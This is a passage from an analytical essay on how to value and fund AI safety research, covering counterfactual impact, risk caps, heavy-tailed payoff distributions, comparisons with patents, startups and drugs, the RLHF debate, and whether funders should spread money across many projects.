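The monetary value of safety research could be what a developer earns or saves from a safer product, or what society would pay for lower risk. The first measure leaves out most of the benefit to everyone else. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the second. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. By the same rule, a project that reduced each person's risk of death by one in a million would be worth $10 per person, or roughly $3.4 billion for the US. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

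A money value lets us compare safety research with other public spending, but it omits people who aren't born yet unless we add them separately. It also becomes unrealistic for large risks. At the same rate, avoiding a 10% risk would be worth $1 million per person, more than most people could pay.

The most direct measure is the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, which is the probability without the project minus the probability with it. This leaves out smaller harms and treats all catastrophes as equally bad. Its main weakness, though, is that nobody can observe it. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a post that tries to put a dollar value on a safety researcher's career, acknowledges that nobody has measured how much research lowers the risk. It assumes that each doubling of all research so far removes 5% of the risk. If the risk is 10%, the next doubling would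 lower it by half a percentage point. (A member of Samotsvety, a forecasting group, later pointed out two errors in the forecasts that the post attributed to the group, but this assumption was a guess from the start.)

### What would have happened anyway

With any of these measures, we can ask how much a result achieved in total, or how much difference it made that this particular project found it, which is the project's counterfactual value. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the example of oxygen, which Carl Scheele discovered in 1772 and Joseph Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery had enormous consequences, but the counterfactual value of Scheele's work was only two years of knowing about oxygen. By contrast, the same post argues that without Richard Montague, linguists would probably have gone a long time before applying logic to the meaning of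 sentences, because the tools came from a different field.

*Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* recommends that researchers who want to make a difference study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. These are hard to identify, because we can see how long the gap was when two people made the same discovery, but when only one did, we have to guess how much later someone else would have made it.

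Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the idea into a formula. If people will be spending R dollars a year on a problem when they solve it, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. It also frees a dollar for other work later, but this usually matters less. Suppose that spending grows steadily and that there is a probability p of a solution before total spending reaches k times its present level. Then, roughly,

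benefit per extra dollar = (B/R) × p/ln k

where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner and R is now current annual spending. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guesses that B is $1,000 billion, R is $5 billion, and there is an even chance of success before total spending grows a hundredfold. The benefit is then 200 × 0.5/4.6, or about $22 per dollar. The formula assumes that other funders do not change their plans in response.

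It also assumes that each year of delay loses about the same amount of value. That is reasonable for fusion, but a safety result may have a deadline. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to the last chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his view that getting an answer earlier matters little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy but a lot for AI safety. If developers need a result before they build a dangerous system, finding it two years earlier gains the result's full value if they build the system within those two years, and otherwise gains nothing. Suppose a result would lower the risk by one percentage point if it came in time, others would find it two years later, and there is a 10% chance that the deadline falls in between. Its expected counterfactual value is then a risk reduction of a tenth of a percentage point.

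Counting only counterfactual value can also change the tail exponent. If the length of the gap is unrelated to a result's importance, the exponent stays the same. But important problems may attract more researchers, who would soon have found the answer anyway. If each tenfold increase in importance halves the chance that a result makes the difference, counterfactual value rises only fivefold, and an exponent of 0.7 becomes 0.7/log₁₀ 5, or 1.0. Royalties, drug sales and startup exits measure total value, so their exponents could be too low for counterfactual value even within their own fields.

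One commenter on the oxygen post objected that a second group's work isn't wasted, because that group can understand and use the discovery sooner. Another thought that an idea's total impact is usually more relevant than the difference a project makes. That may be true for a historian, but a funder deciding whether to support the project can affect only that difference.

### The risk itself as an upper limit

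Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%, and we measure a project's payoff by how much it lowers that probability. The largest possible payoff is 0.1, from a project that removes the danger completely. If we ignore projects that do harm, every payoff is between 0 and 0.1, so the mean cannot exceed 0.1 and the standard deviation cannot exceed 0.05, whatever the shape of the distribution. The payoffs therefore cannot have an infinite mean or variance, though they could still follow a power law up to the cap.

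Safety research can also do harm, which widens the range of possible outcomes but doesn't change this conclusion. A commenter on *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* believes that much past safety research sped up AI development by making AI easier to commercialise. If the risk is 10%, a project could in principle lower it by at most 10 percentage points or raise it by as many as 90.

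Payoffs in money have a cap too, as Chen and Wang acknowledge. They defend infinite-mean models because these fit many data sets better, and they warn that adding a bound can give "varying or even misleading results". A cap therefore does not distinguish safety research from patents or startups. How much the cap matters depends on how far it lies above the payoffs a funder is likely to see.

### When a distant cap starts to matter

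For an illustration, suppose that payoffs follow a power law with an exponent of 0.7. The smallest payoff is a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, and the cap is one in ten, so the cap is 100,000 times the minimum. If a Pareto distribution stops at c times its minimum, then

mean/minimum = α/(1 − α) × (c^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − c^(−α))

With these numbers, α/(1 − α) is 2.33, c^0.3 is 31.6, and the denominator on the right is almost exactly 1. The mean is therefore 2.33 × 30.6, or about 71 times the smallest payoff, while the median is 2.7 times the smallest payoff. About one project in 800 lowers the risk by more than one percentage point, and these projects account for half of the mean. A funder who supports 100 projects has an 88% chance of funding none of them.

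Without a cap, about one project in 3,000, or one in (cap/minimum)^0.7, would exceed the cap of one in ten, so the cap starts to bind only after roughly 3,000 independent projects. In a group of 100, there is about a 3% chance that any project would have exceeded it. The other 97% of the time, the group's results would be exactly the same kind as those from an uncapped power law with an infinite mean.

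Chen and colleagues prove something similar for their finding that spreading money more evenly raises the chance of exceeding any given total. With a cap, the finding no longer holds for every total, but it still holds over a wide range if the cap is high enough. In the example, an even split between two projects is at least as likely as a 75–25 split to exceed any combined reduction between one in a million and 2.5 percentage points. The guaranteed range shrinks as the number of projects grows, and with 100 projects it ends below 0.1 percentage points. (Chen and colleagues count any payoff that would have exceeded the cap as equal to it, rather than excluding it. This would raise the mean in the example from 71 to 103 times the minimum.)

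The cap also depends on how large the risk is, and forecasters disagree widely about that. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* cites a tournament in which forecasters with strong records put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a comparable outcome at 5%. The table keeps the exponent at 0.7 and the smallest payoff at one in a million.

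| Risk of catastrophe | Mean, as a multiple of the smallest payoff | Projects before the cap starts to bind |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 25 | 320 |
| 5% | 58 | 1,900 |
| 10% | 71 | 3,200 |
| 20% | 89 | 5,100 |
| 100% | 145 | 15,800 |

Doubling the cap from 10% to 20% raises the mean payoff by nearly a quarter. But if each project removes a fixed fraction of the existing risk, doubling the risk doubles every payoff and therefore the mean.

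A distant cap therefore hardly affects the results that a funder with a few hundred projects will typically see. But it changes the expected value of even a single project from infinity to 71 in a million, and the funder needs a finite figure to compare the project with other uses of the money.

A second limit, which takes effect sooner, is that all projects together cannot remove more than the whole risk. In the example, about 1,400 projects with the average payoff would eliminate a 10% risk. The payoffs of 3,000 projects therefore cannot all be independent, because each success leaves less risk for the others to remove. A method that halves the risk removes five percentage points when the risk is 10%, but only two and a half if another project has already halved it.

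This also provides a check on the assumed numbers. *Whose Safety?* counted about 2,000 safety papers from 2023 to 2025. If these papers had lowered the risk by an average of 71 in a million each, together they would have lowered it by 14 percentage points, more than the 10% at stake. The assumed numbers could describe large research programmes, but if the exponent is 0.7, the smallest payoff from a single paper must be much lower than assumed. With a minimum of one in a hundred million, the average payoff is about 3 in a million, and the cap starts to bind only after about 79,000 projects.

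### If the future has enormous value

If we measure the payoffs of safety research in lives or wellbeing, they could be far larger than the upper limit on probability suggests, because the value of what a catastrophe would destroy may have no such limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates that if humanity faced only natural risks, it could expect to survive for at least a few hundred thousand years and perhaps millions. With a constant population, 800,000 years would contain 10,000 lifetimes of 80 years, so counting future people could make the stakes roughly 10,000 times as large as counting only people alive today.

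However, this does not affect comparisons between projects that protect the same future. If V is the value of avoiding the catastrophe and r is a project's reduction in its probability, the project is worth V × r. A project that lowers the risk by 100 in a million is worth 100 times as much as one that lowers it by one in a million, whether V is 8 billion lives or a trillion times that. Because V multiplies every payoff equally, the ranking of these projects, the top tenth's share of their total value and the tail exponent are the same for any V. A larger V is still a reason to spend more on safety research as a whole.

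A funder also can't reduce uncertainty about V by supporting more projects. If the future turns out to be worth half as much as expected, all the projects are worth half as much. Chen and colleagues study a model in which each payoff is 1 plus a ratio. The numerator is an ordinary random quantity, and the denominator is shared by all the projects, so a very small denominator makes all the payoffs huge together. In this model, an even spread still does better than an uneven one, but only slightly. With an exponent of 0.7, spreading money over any number of projects instead of funding one raises the chance of a very large average payoff by at most about 10%. If the payoffs were independent, spreading money over 100 projects would make such an average about four times as likely.

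If V is finite but its expected value is infinite, every project that lowers the risk at all has an infinite expected value, so expected values cannot rank the projects. The project that lowers the risk more is still better at every possible V. The problem is harder if the world contains infinite value. In *Infinite Ethics* (2011), Bostrom points out that adding or subtracting a finite amount of good leaves an infinite total unchanged, so it seems that nobody can make the world better or worse. He examines several solutions and finds that none works perfectly. Funders can avoid part of the problem by comparing reductions in probability directly, as long as the same future is at stake for each project.

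V no longer cancels out when projects affect different futures. One project might prevent human extinction while another prevents a disaster that people would recover from within a century. If extinction is a thousand times worse, reducing its probability by one in a million is worth as much as reducing the probability of the other disaster by one in a thousand. Even projects aimed at the same catastrophe can affect futures of different value. For example, one project might help only if AI advances slowly, and the future that follows slow progress might be better or worse than the one that follows fast progress.

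Some research may also change how long humanity survives after avoiding an AI catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates this expected lifespan as 1/m, where m is the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If the risk from AI is 10%, halving m adds nine times as many expected years as eliminating the AI risk would, because it doubles the length of a future that humanity already has a 90% chance of reaching. As m approaches zero, 1/m grows without bound, so the present risk from AI does not limit this kind of payoff.

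The timing of progress can also matter. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) considers a programme that speeds up science by a year, and so adds a year of exposure to dangerous technology, but also permanently lowers the yearly risk of extinction. In one case the reduction is 0.26% of the risk, so the programme would need about 385 years to make up for the extra year if we simply add up the yearly risks. Safety research that also speeds up AI involves a similar trade-off, so its value depends on how long the danger lasts as well as on how much it lowers the risk.

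If each project affects a different future, the values V of those futures could follow a power law. Suppose the exponent is 0.8, and the values are independent of one another and of the reductions in probability r. The payoffs V × r then also have an exponent of 0.8 far out in the tail, so their mean is infinite even though no project can remove more than the whole risk.

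## Does any commercial estimate carry over to AI safety research?

Nobody can observe how much a safety project lowers the probability of catastrophe, so it is tempting to take an exponent from patents, startups or drugs and assume that safety research has a similar one. That is reasonable only if five things are true:

1. A similar process produces both kinds of payoff.
2. Private profit is distributed like benefit to society.
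3. The units are comparable, although a patent, a company and a research agenda differ greatly in size.
4. The samples leave out projects in comparable ways.
5. Payoffs are positive, and we can credit each one to a single project.

Many differences between the fields would not change the exponent. It would be the same if every safety result were worth a thousand times as much as a patent, or if nine-tenths of safety projects achieved nothing. It would change only if a difference grew or shrank with the size of the payoff.

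### How safety results become valuable

Safety researchers, like industrial researchers, try many ideas and most fail, but frequent failure does not by itself produce a heavy tail. In simulations by Scherer and colleagues, profits resembled the real data only when markets were very unequal in size. A safety result also has to be correct, work on more capable models and reach developers in time. The probability of each is at most one, so any heavy tail must come mainly from differences in how important the problems are or how widely people use the solutions.

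Growth in use can produce a power law if it stops at a random time, but the exponent depends on how fast use grows and how soon it stops, and nobody seems to have measured either for safety methods. If the use of a method doubles every year until a new way of training AI makes it obsolete, the exponent is 0.48 when obsolescence takes three years on average and 1.44 when it takes one. Growth also reaches a limit quickly if the only users are a handful of leading developers.

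Success attracts money in safety research, as it does among startups. On the platform Manifund, selected individuals called regrantors give away donors' money. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, they gave the research organisation Timaeus its first funding in 2023, a total of $143,000. Timaeus later merged with another organisation, Resolution, and received a grant of $160 million. But that grant reflects one funder's judgement, whereas a startup's revenue depends on many customers.

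Safety results may also depend on one another more than products do. Suppose an AI system is safe only if developers solve three separate problems, and they have a 50% chance of solving each. A project that solves one of them raises the chance of a safe system from 12.5% to 25%. If developers had a 90% chance of solving each of the other two, the same project would raise it from 40.5% to 81%. Other people's work can therefore more than triple the value of a result, in this case from 12.5 to 40.5 percentage points.

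### Private profit and benefit to society

Innovation seems to benefit society far more than it benefits innovators, but the evidence is about averages. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) reports that most estimates of the rate of return to research lie between 30% and just over 100%, and shows that these are lower bounds on the return to society. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2020) looks at the whole economy and finds benefits many times the cost, even under conservative assumptions.

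Their calculation gives the net result of effects that work in opposite directions. The profit a company earns by taking customers from a rival is not a gain to society, while imitators and later inventors benefit from an innovation without paying for it. The American think tank ITIF (2020) also mentions higher productivity in firms that use an innovation.

We can't infer the shape of the tail from an average. Suppose a hundred projects earn an average profit of $2 million and are worth an average of $10 million to society. These averages would fit a case where every project is worth five times its profit to society, so that profits and social benefits have the same tail exponent. They would also fit a case where 99 projects are worth exactly their profit and one is worth $800 million more than its profit.

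The exponent for social benefit depends on whether innovators keep a smaller share of the largest benefits. If a tenfold increase in social benefit raises profit only fivefold, the exponent of 0.87 for German patents becomes 0.61 for social benefit. If large profits come partly from rivals, so that profit rises twentyfold when social benefit rises tenfold, the exponent becomes 1.13. Either is possible, and few studies seem to compare the distributions of profit and social benefit directly.

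Much safety research produces no profit to convert. A researcher who publishes a free method earns a salary whether the method turns out to be useless or essential.

Health programmes offer a comparison that does not involve profit. *Charity cost-effectiveness really does follow a power law* is a post on the EA Forum, a website for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It gives a tail exponent of 1.11 for the cost-effectiveness of health interventions in DCP3, a large international review. A goodness-of-fit test gave no evidence against a power law (p = 0.79), but a lognormal might have passed too.

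An earlier edition of the same review gives a similar result. Max Daniel's *Collection of existing material on ‘impact being heavy-tailed’* quotes a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that if funders spent equally on every intervention in that edition, the best fifth would produce 80% of the benefits. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.16. Benefits to people can therefore be about as unequal as profits. But the interventions are mostly established treatments, and the value of finding a new one may be distributed quite differently.

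### Grants, papers and research agendas

Safety research has no standard unit comparable to a patent, a startup or a drug. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave away $400 million in 226 grants in 2025, while Manifund gave away $6 million in 234. Their average grants were about $1.8 million and $26,000, a ratio of about 70 to 1. The largest gap between individual grants is wider still. The $160 million grant to Resolution was 64,000 times as large as the $2,500 that Manifund's regrantors gave to Neuronpedia, which builds tools for studying the inside of AI models.

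If we count the total value of each grant, this variation in size can determine the exponent. Suppose value per dollar has an exponent of 1.3, grant sizes have an exponent of 1.1, and the two are unrelated. Total value then has an exponent of 1.1, because the product of the two takes the exponent of the heavier tail. Investors avoid this problem by dividing the payoff by the amount invested, and funders could do the same if they could measure the payoff.

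The distribution of payoffs across research agendas can look very different from the distribution across papers, because one agenda can produce hundreds of papers. There are also far fewer agendas than patents. With 20 agendas in the tail, even the Hill estimator would have a standard error of about 22% of the estimate, so an estimate of 1.0 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.6 to 1.4.

### Which projects we hear about

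Commercial samples mostly leave out early failures, which doesn't change a true tail exponent. A sample of safety projects is more likely to leave out work for reasons related to its value. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked for public information on 23 grants made by a fund that supports AI safety and related work, and found very little on six, which had received 36% of the money. Some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

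If a result ten times as valuable is three times as likely to become known, a true exponent of 1.5 looks like 1.02, so the tail looks too heavy. But AI companies may keep some of their most useful safety work secret, which would make the tail look too light.

The samples would also be young. *Whose Safety?* counted safety papers from 2023 to 2025, and 63% of them appeared in 2025. The German patents, by contrast, had run their full term before their owners valued them. If safety results gain value unevenly over the years, as startups do, an exponent estimated now could be much higher than one estimated for the same results in ten years.

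### Harm and shared credit

An investor can't lose more than the amount invested, but a safety project can do more harm than it cost. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020), in *Counterproductive Altruism*, argue, without measuring it, that the usual reasons to expect a few enormously beneficial projects are also reasons to expect a few enormously harmful ones. We can't use commercial exponents to test this, because the Hill estimator and the rank-size regression both use logarithms, and negative numbers have no logarithm.

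Suppose one project in 1,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by a percentage point, one in 1,000 raises it by the same amount, and the rest have almost no effect. Someone who reviews 100 projects has an 82% chance of seeing neither of the first two kinds. Yet if one of those kinds were slightly more common than the other, it would determine whether the average project lowers or raises the risk.

Credit is also harder to divide in AI safety, because several funders can claim the same success, whereas a startup's investors each own a known share of the company. Manifund estimates that its early grants to Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, have returned about ten times their value, but acknowledges that Apollo had already received $2 million from other funders. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, quotes Apollo's head as saying that Apollo would not exist without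 the programme. A founder of Timaeus says MATS probably sped up Timaeus's research agenda by more than a year.

All these claims can be true at once. If a success worth 100 needed both a training programme and an early grant, each has a counterfactual value of 100. Adding these values counts the success twice. Double counting leaves the exponent unchanged if every success has the same number of claimants. But if the number of claimants doubles with each tenfold increase in value, an exponent of 1.2 falls to 0.9.

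### What people have measured

Nobody seems to have published a tail exponent for the value of AI safety research. The available figures measure citations, expert opinion or later funding.

*Whose fairness?* (2026) counted citations for 692 papers on bias in AI, a field close to AI safety. The median was 9 and the mean 93.5. If the counts are roughly lognormal, σ is 2.16, almost the same as for the value of European patents. The Hill estimator would then give a tail exponent of about 0.98 for the top tenth of papers and 1.36 for the top hundredth. That is a much heavier tail than for patent citations, which have exponents of 3 to 5.

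Citations to machine learning papers in general are similarly unequal. Of the 5,155 papers that twelve leading conferences published in 2016, the top 1% had received 52.7% of the citations a few years later, and the top 0.1% had received 30.4%. In a Pareto distribution, those shares correspond to exponents of 1.16 and 1.21, though this method can't give an exponent below one. The most cited paper, which introduced a training algorithm called Adam, had 11.6% of all the citations. Safety papers may well have a similar distribution, since 97% of those in *Whose Safety?* appeared at mainstream AI venues. But citations measure influence on other researchers, and *Whose Safety?* found that safety papers rarely use evidence from deployed systems.

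*Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) describes an attempt to estimate value directly, in which six researchers each spent an hour or two comparing 15 very different research documents. One researcher's values covered about 5 orders of magnitude and another's more than 12. If the values came from a Pareto distribution, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest of 15 would average 3.25/α, so these ranges imply exponents of about 0.28 and 0.11. Both are far below any commercial estimate, but the difference between them shows how little the two researchers agreed. Researchers also gave inconsistent answers when the same comparison came up in a different form.

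In a similar exercise, six participants estimated the relative value of the nine AI safety grants of more than $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018. Many of them gave most of the value to a single grant. One participant gave 71% to a grant for research on the global politics of AI at Oxford, 3.3 times as much as to the next most valuable grant. The participants mostly agreed after an hour's discussion. But before the discussion, a participant's two ranges for the same grant, made by different methods, often did not overlap, so the agreement may have come more from the discussion than from knowledge of the grants.

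Funders' reviews mostly sort grants into categories. Sempere judged six of the 23 grants more successful than expected, five as successful as expected and six less successful, and had too little information to judge the other six. These categories help estimate a success rate but not a tail exponent, because one of the six best grants could have been worth a thousand times as much as another. The reviewed grants also included a community centre in Moscow and a YouTube channel about AI safety. The channel's average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere notes that its value depends on whether viewers become researchers or donors, or whether the videos change society more broadly.

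Manifund has published the closest figure to a venture investor's return multiple. It calculates that the $143,000 for Timaeus has "grown 53x" to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it has spent on all its regrants. Even if every other grant had returned nothing, the programme would have returned nearly 1.5 times what it spent. But the multiple measures what a later funder was willing to pay, and Manifund's review gives multiples for only two grants, both picked as examples of success. Manifund argues that a few successes can prove the programme's value because giving depends on hits. This argument holds only if later funding is a good measure of a grant's contribution to safety.

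Other evaluations use measures that would hide a heavy tail. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* cites the finding that over 80% of MATS alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, a figure that counts every job equally. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* compares projects by the probability that a named outsider will take a costly action based on their work by the end of 2028. For one campaign group, a single parliamentarian's signature would meet this criterion, so a hundred signatures would count no more than one.

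Even these simple outcomes lack a comparison group. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, found that none of 17 training programmes had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. In a survey by MATS, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But in another MATS survey, which 46% of alumni answered, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that motivated might have entered the field anyway.

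### What people have only asserted

Many funders of safety research believe that impact has a heavy tail. Daniel's collection quotes Open Philanthropy's expectation that "the very few best projects" will account for much or most of its impact. In *Some cruxes on impactful alternatives to AI policy work*, Ben Pace claims that the impact of small groups has become much more heavy-tailed since the industrial revolution. Both views are plausible, but neither comes with an estimate for safety research.

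The available data often don't measure how much good was done. For example, Daniel's collection includes the finding that fewer than 1% of donors gave half of the donations recorded by Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge part of their income to charity. This shows only how unequal the donations are.

Part of the disagreement is about what "heavy-tailed" means. A reader of *How much does performance differ between people?*, by Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd, objected that a distribution can be heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense without being very concentrated. For example, a lognormal with σ = 0.5 counts as heavy-tailed, but its top 1% holds only about 3% of the total, compared with 43% when σ = 2.15.

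Sceptics have not measured the distribution for safety research either. *Critique of the notion that impact follows a power-law distribution* (Weiler, 2024) was first titled "There are no massive differences in impact between individuals". Weiler changed the title a day later and subsequently softened some of the conclusions, but stood by most of the essay. The two sides would be easier to compare if they gave ratios. Believing that a project at the 99th percentile is ten times as valuable as one at the 90th implies an exponent of about one over that range, while believing it is three times as valuable implies about 2.1.

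### The case of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is one of the most widely adopted results of safety research. People compare a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT.

The value of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety is disputed. Paul Christiano, who worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021, defends it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that researchers need to implement basic solutions before they can make progress on harder problems, that several more ambitious proposals use the same techniques, and that RLHF helps researchers produce realistic failures to study. Critics answer that RLHF speeds up dangerous progress by making AI more profitable,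 and that it may hide bad behaviour without removing the cause.

In the comments, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate the speed-up. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI and credited most of its success to human feedback. Christiano thought the chat interface and easy access mattered more, and that training on good example dialogues would have worked about as well. Comparisons between models do not settle the disagreement, because successive models may have differed in other ways.

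The two were closer on the size of the effect. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion would be a 2–5% increase. Christiano estimated that such an increase could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can) by one or two weeks. Habryka thought the $10 billion would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment, which would raise the estimate to three to ten weeks.

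Suppose that each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. A one-week speed-up then raises the risk by 0.04 points, and a ten-week speed-up raises it by 0.38 points. If human feedback lowered the risk by one point apart from the speed-up, it was clearly worthwhile. If it lowered the risk by 0.1 points, whether it did good or harm depends on whose guess about the speed-up is right.

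We would also have to ask what would have happened without the early work. Christiano writes that other people would increasingly have developed the method for commercial reasons. One commenter replied that his work must then have been neutral at best, since its benefits would have arrived without him too. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, still matters. He is right, but then both the benefit and the harm of the early work depend on how much sooner the method arrived.

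All five assumptions are doubtful for human feedback. The method spread partly because it made products better, so its commercial value is poor evidence of its value for safety. The unit could be the first paper in 2017, several years of work at OpenAI, or everything that other companies built on the method. We are discussing it because it succeeded, while less successful ideas from the same years get little attention. Several teams share the credit, and the payoff may be negative. Human feedback would be near the top of a sample ranked by adoption or revenue and would strongly affect the estimated exponent, but it could be anywhere in a sample ranked by reduction in risk, including at the bottom.

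### How each commercial sample compares

| Data set | Tail exponent | What it matches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners' valuations of patents | 0.43–0.87 | Single research results, valued in hindsight | Benefits to others, harm, unpatented work |
| University royalties | 0.61–0.71 | Discoveries made in academic research | Results that anyone can use for free |
| Patent citations | 3–5 | Influence on later work | Most differences in value |
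| Startup return multiples | about 0.9–1.4 | Payoff per dollar on early, risky projects | Benefits to others, losses larger than the stake |
| Drug profits | 1.2–1.4 | Long development, and testing before use | Benefits beyond what patients and insurers pay |
| Film grosses | 1.3–1.5 | Funding decisions made before anyone knows the result | Research itself, and any lasting use |

University royalties are the closest match to the process of AI safety research, because they come from research that often starts without a commercial aim. However, the fitted slopes are probably too low, and a licence earns money only if the university can stop others from using the discovery for free. Patent valuations have the same problem, and they also depend on the owners' opinions.

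Startup multiples are a better match for a funder's decision, since they relate the payoff to the money spent and include many projects that failed. But they depend on companies growing for years by selling to more customers. A safety method that all the leading developers have adopted can't gain value that way, although it may become more valuable if the systems it protects become more powerful.

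Drugs are useful mainly as an example of how limits on use can thin the tail. The number of patients can limit a drug's payoff, much as the number of developers can limit a safety method's. Citations would be the easiest of these measures to collect for safety research, but the exponents for patents are a poor guide even to paper citations, which seem to have a much heavier tail.

The exponents for royalties and startups are a reasonable range to try in a model of safety funding, but they are not estimates for safety research. Some are below one and some above, so they leave open whether the mean would be finite without a cap. They also describe only the beneficial tail, and no commercial sample can be used to estimate the harmful one.

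## What each regime would mean for funding research

Funders of safety research don't know the tail exponent of its payoffs. Some decisions don't depend on it, because the same advice follows from any very unequal distribution. But the exponent does affect how widely to spread a fixed budget and how much skill a funder needs to benefit from being selective.

### Advice that holds in every regime

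Scherer and Harhoff drew three conclusions for technology policy from their eight sets of payoffs. The first is that governments should judge a programme by its few big successes and not mark it down for having many failures. This requires only that payoffs are concentrated, because the failures and modest successes are then weak evidence of how well a programme did.

But a small programme can miss successes through bad luck. If each of its 20 projects is as likely to succeed as the average project, there is still a 12% chance that none is in the top tenth, and an 82% chance that none is in the top hundredth. The rule therefore works better for large programmes, or for several small ones combined.

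Second, a funder often has to support many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success. A funder who chooses at random needs 22 projects for a 90% chance of at least one from the top tenth, and 230 for one from the top hundredth. These numbers are the same for any distribution of payoffs.

Third, the average payoff of even a large portfolio varies a great deal. Under the lognormal that roughly matches European patents, the standard deviation of one payoff is ten times the mean. The average of 100 independent payoffs then has a standard deviation as large as the mean, and reducing it to a fifth of the mean would take 2,500 projects. Few research funders have that many, so even the mildest of the four regimes leaves them exposed to luck.

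### Why an infinite mean favours spreading

Chen and colleagues prove that if the tail exponent is one or less, spreading money across projects raises the chance of exceeding any given total payoff.

1. Take two projects with unequal shares of the budget, and move some money from the larger share to the smaller.
2. Show by calculus that this raises the probability that their combined payoff exceeds any given amount.
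3. Add the independent payoffs of all the other projects, which does not reverse the ranking.
4. Repeat. A finite number of such moves turns any division of the budget into any more even one.

The reason is easiest to see for very high totals. Suppose a funder divides the same budget among 50 projects instead of 5. Each project gets a tenth as much money, so its payoff per dollar has to be ten times as large to have the same effect on the total. At an exponent of 0.7, each project is about a fifth as likely to have a payoff that large, but there are ten times as many projects, so the chance of a very high total roughly doubles. At an exponent of 1.3, each project is about a twentieth as likely to have one, so the chance roughly halves.

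The table gives approximate results for the whole comparison. Payoffs per dollar follow a Pareto distribution, and the unit is the smallest possible payoff.

| Average payoff per dollar | Exponent 0.7, 5 projects | Exponent 0.7, 50 projects | Exponent 1.3, 5 projects | Exponent 1.3, 50 projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of more than 2 | 94% | almost 100% | 67% | 99% |
| Median | 6.6 | 21 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
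| Chance of more than 100 | 6.8% | 15% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Expected value | infinite | infinite | 4.3 | 4.3 |

At 0.7, the 50 projects do better than the 5 in every row where the two portfolios can be compared, so no funder who prefers more to less has a reason to choose the 5. At 1.3, the two portfolios have the same expected value, but the 50 projects are much less likely to do badly and also less likely to do extremely well.

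So with a finite mean, the choice depends on the funder's attitude to risk. Chen and colleagues prove that an expected-utility maximiser prefers more even portfolios for all independent, identically distributed payoffs with a finite mean only if they are risk-averse or risk-neutral. A philanthropist who counts every unit of good equally is risk-neutral, and has no reason to prefer 50 projects to 5 unless the two portfolios differ in some other way. Chen and colleagues suggest that infinite means could explain why venture capital firms, which may not be risk-averse, hold so many startups. Another possible explanation is that the firms' own investors dislike large losses.

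Real payoffs rarely follow a Pareto distribution across their whole range. If they follow one only above some level, the result still holds for average payoffs above that level. But it is sensitive to the distribution's exact shape. The St. Petersburg lottery, for example, has an exponent of one but pays only in powers of two. One ticket has a 25% chance of paying at least 8 dollars, while the average of three tickets has only a 23.8% chance of reaching that amount. Chen and colleagues' proof that more tickets are better at every threshold covers only cases where the number of tickets doubles, once or repeatedly.

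Equal shares may not be best when a funder knows that one field has a much heavier tail than another. In a numerical example with exponents of 0.15 and 0.75, where most of the money was already in the project with the heavier tail, making the split more even did not seem to help at every threshold.

### What a cap changes

Safety payoffs measured as reductions in risk have a cap, so the theorem is guaranteed to hold for them only up to a certain average payoff. Chen and colleagues put that limit at the cap multiplied by the smallest share in the less even split.

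The same reasoning applies when we compare 5 projects with 50. If one of 50 projects reaches the cap, their average is at least a fiftieth of the cap, so the cap cannot affect the chance of exceeding any lower average. With the earlier example's cap of 100,000 times the smallest payoff, a fiftieth of the cap is 2,000 times the smallest payoff. The medians and probabilities in the table for an exponent of 0.7 would therefore all stay the same.

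Both portfolios would now have the same finite expected value, 103 times the smallest payoff if any payoff above the cap counts as equal to it. The 5 projects typically do worse, but they make up for it with a better chance of some extremely high averages, above 2,000. A funder who maximises expected value would be indifferent again, even though 50 projects would do better in almost any comparison the funder is likely to see. Anyone who puts even a little extra weight on avoiding poor results should choose the 50.

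### AngelList's ten-company portfolios

The investor Peter Thiel has advised venture capitalists to back only "seven or eight promising companies", each of which could return ten times the investment. Othman drew random portfolios of roughly this size from AngelList's 1,808 investments and compared their returns with the market return, which is the average across all the investments. The table adds the effect of fees.

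| Fees deducted | Portfolios that the market beat, real data | Portfolios that the market beat, simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 73% |
| From the ten-company portfolios only | 82% | 84% |
| From both | 74% | 78% |

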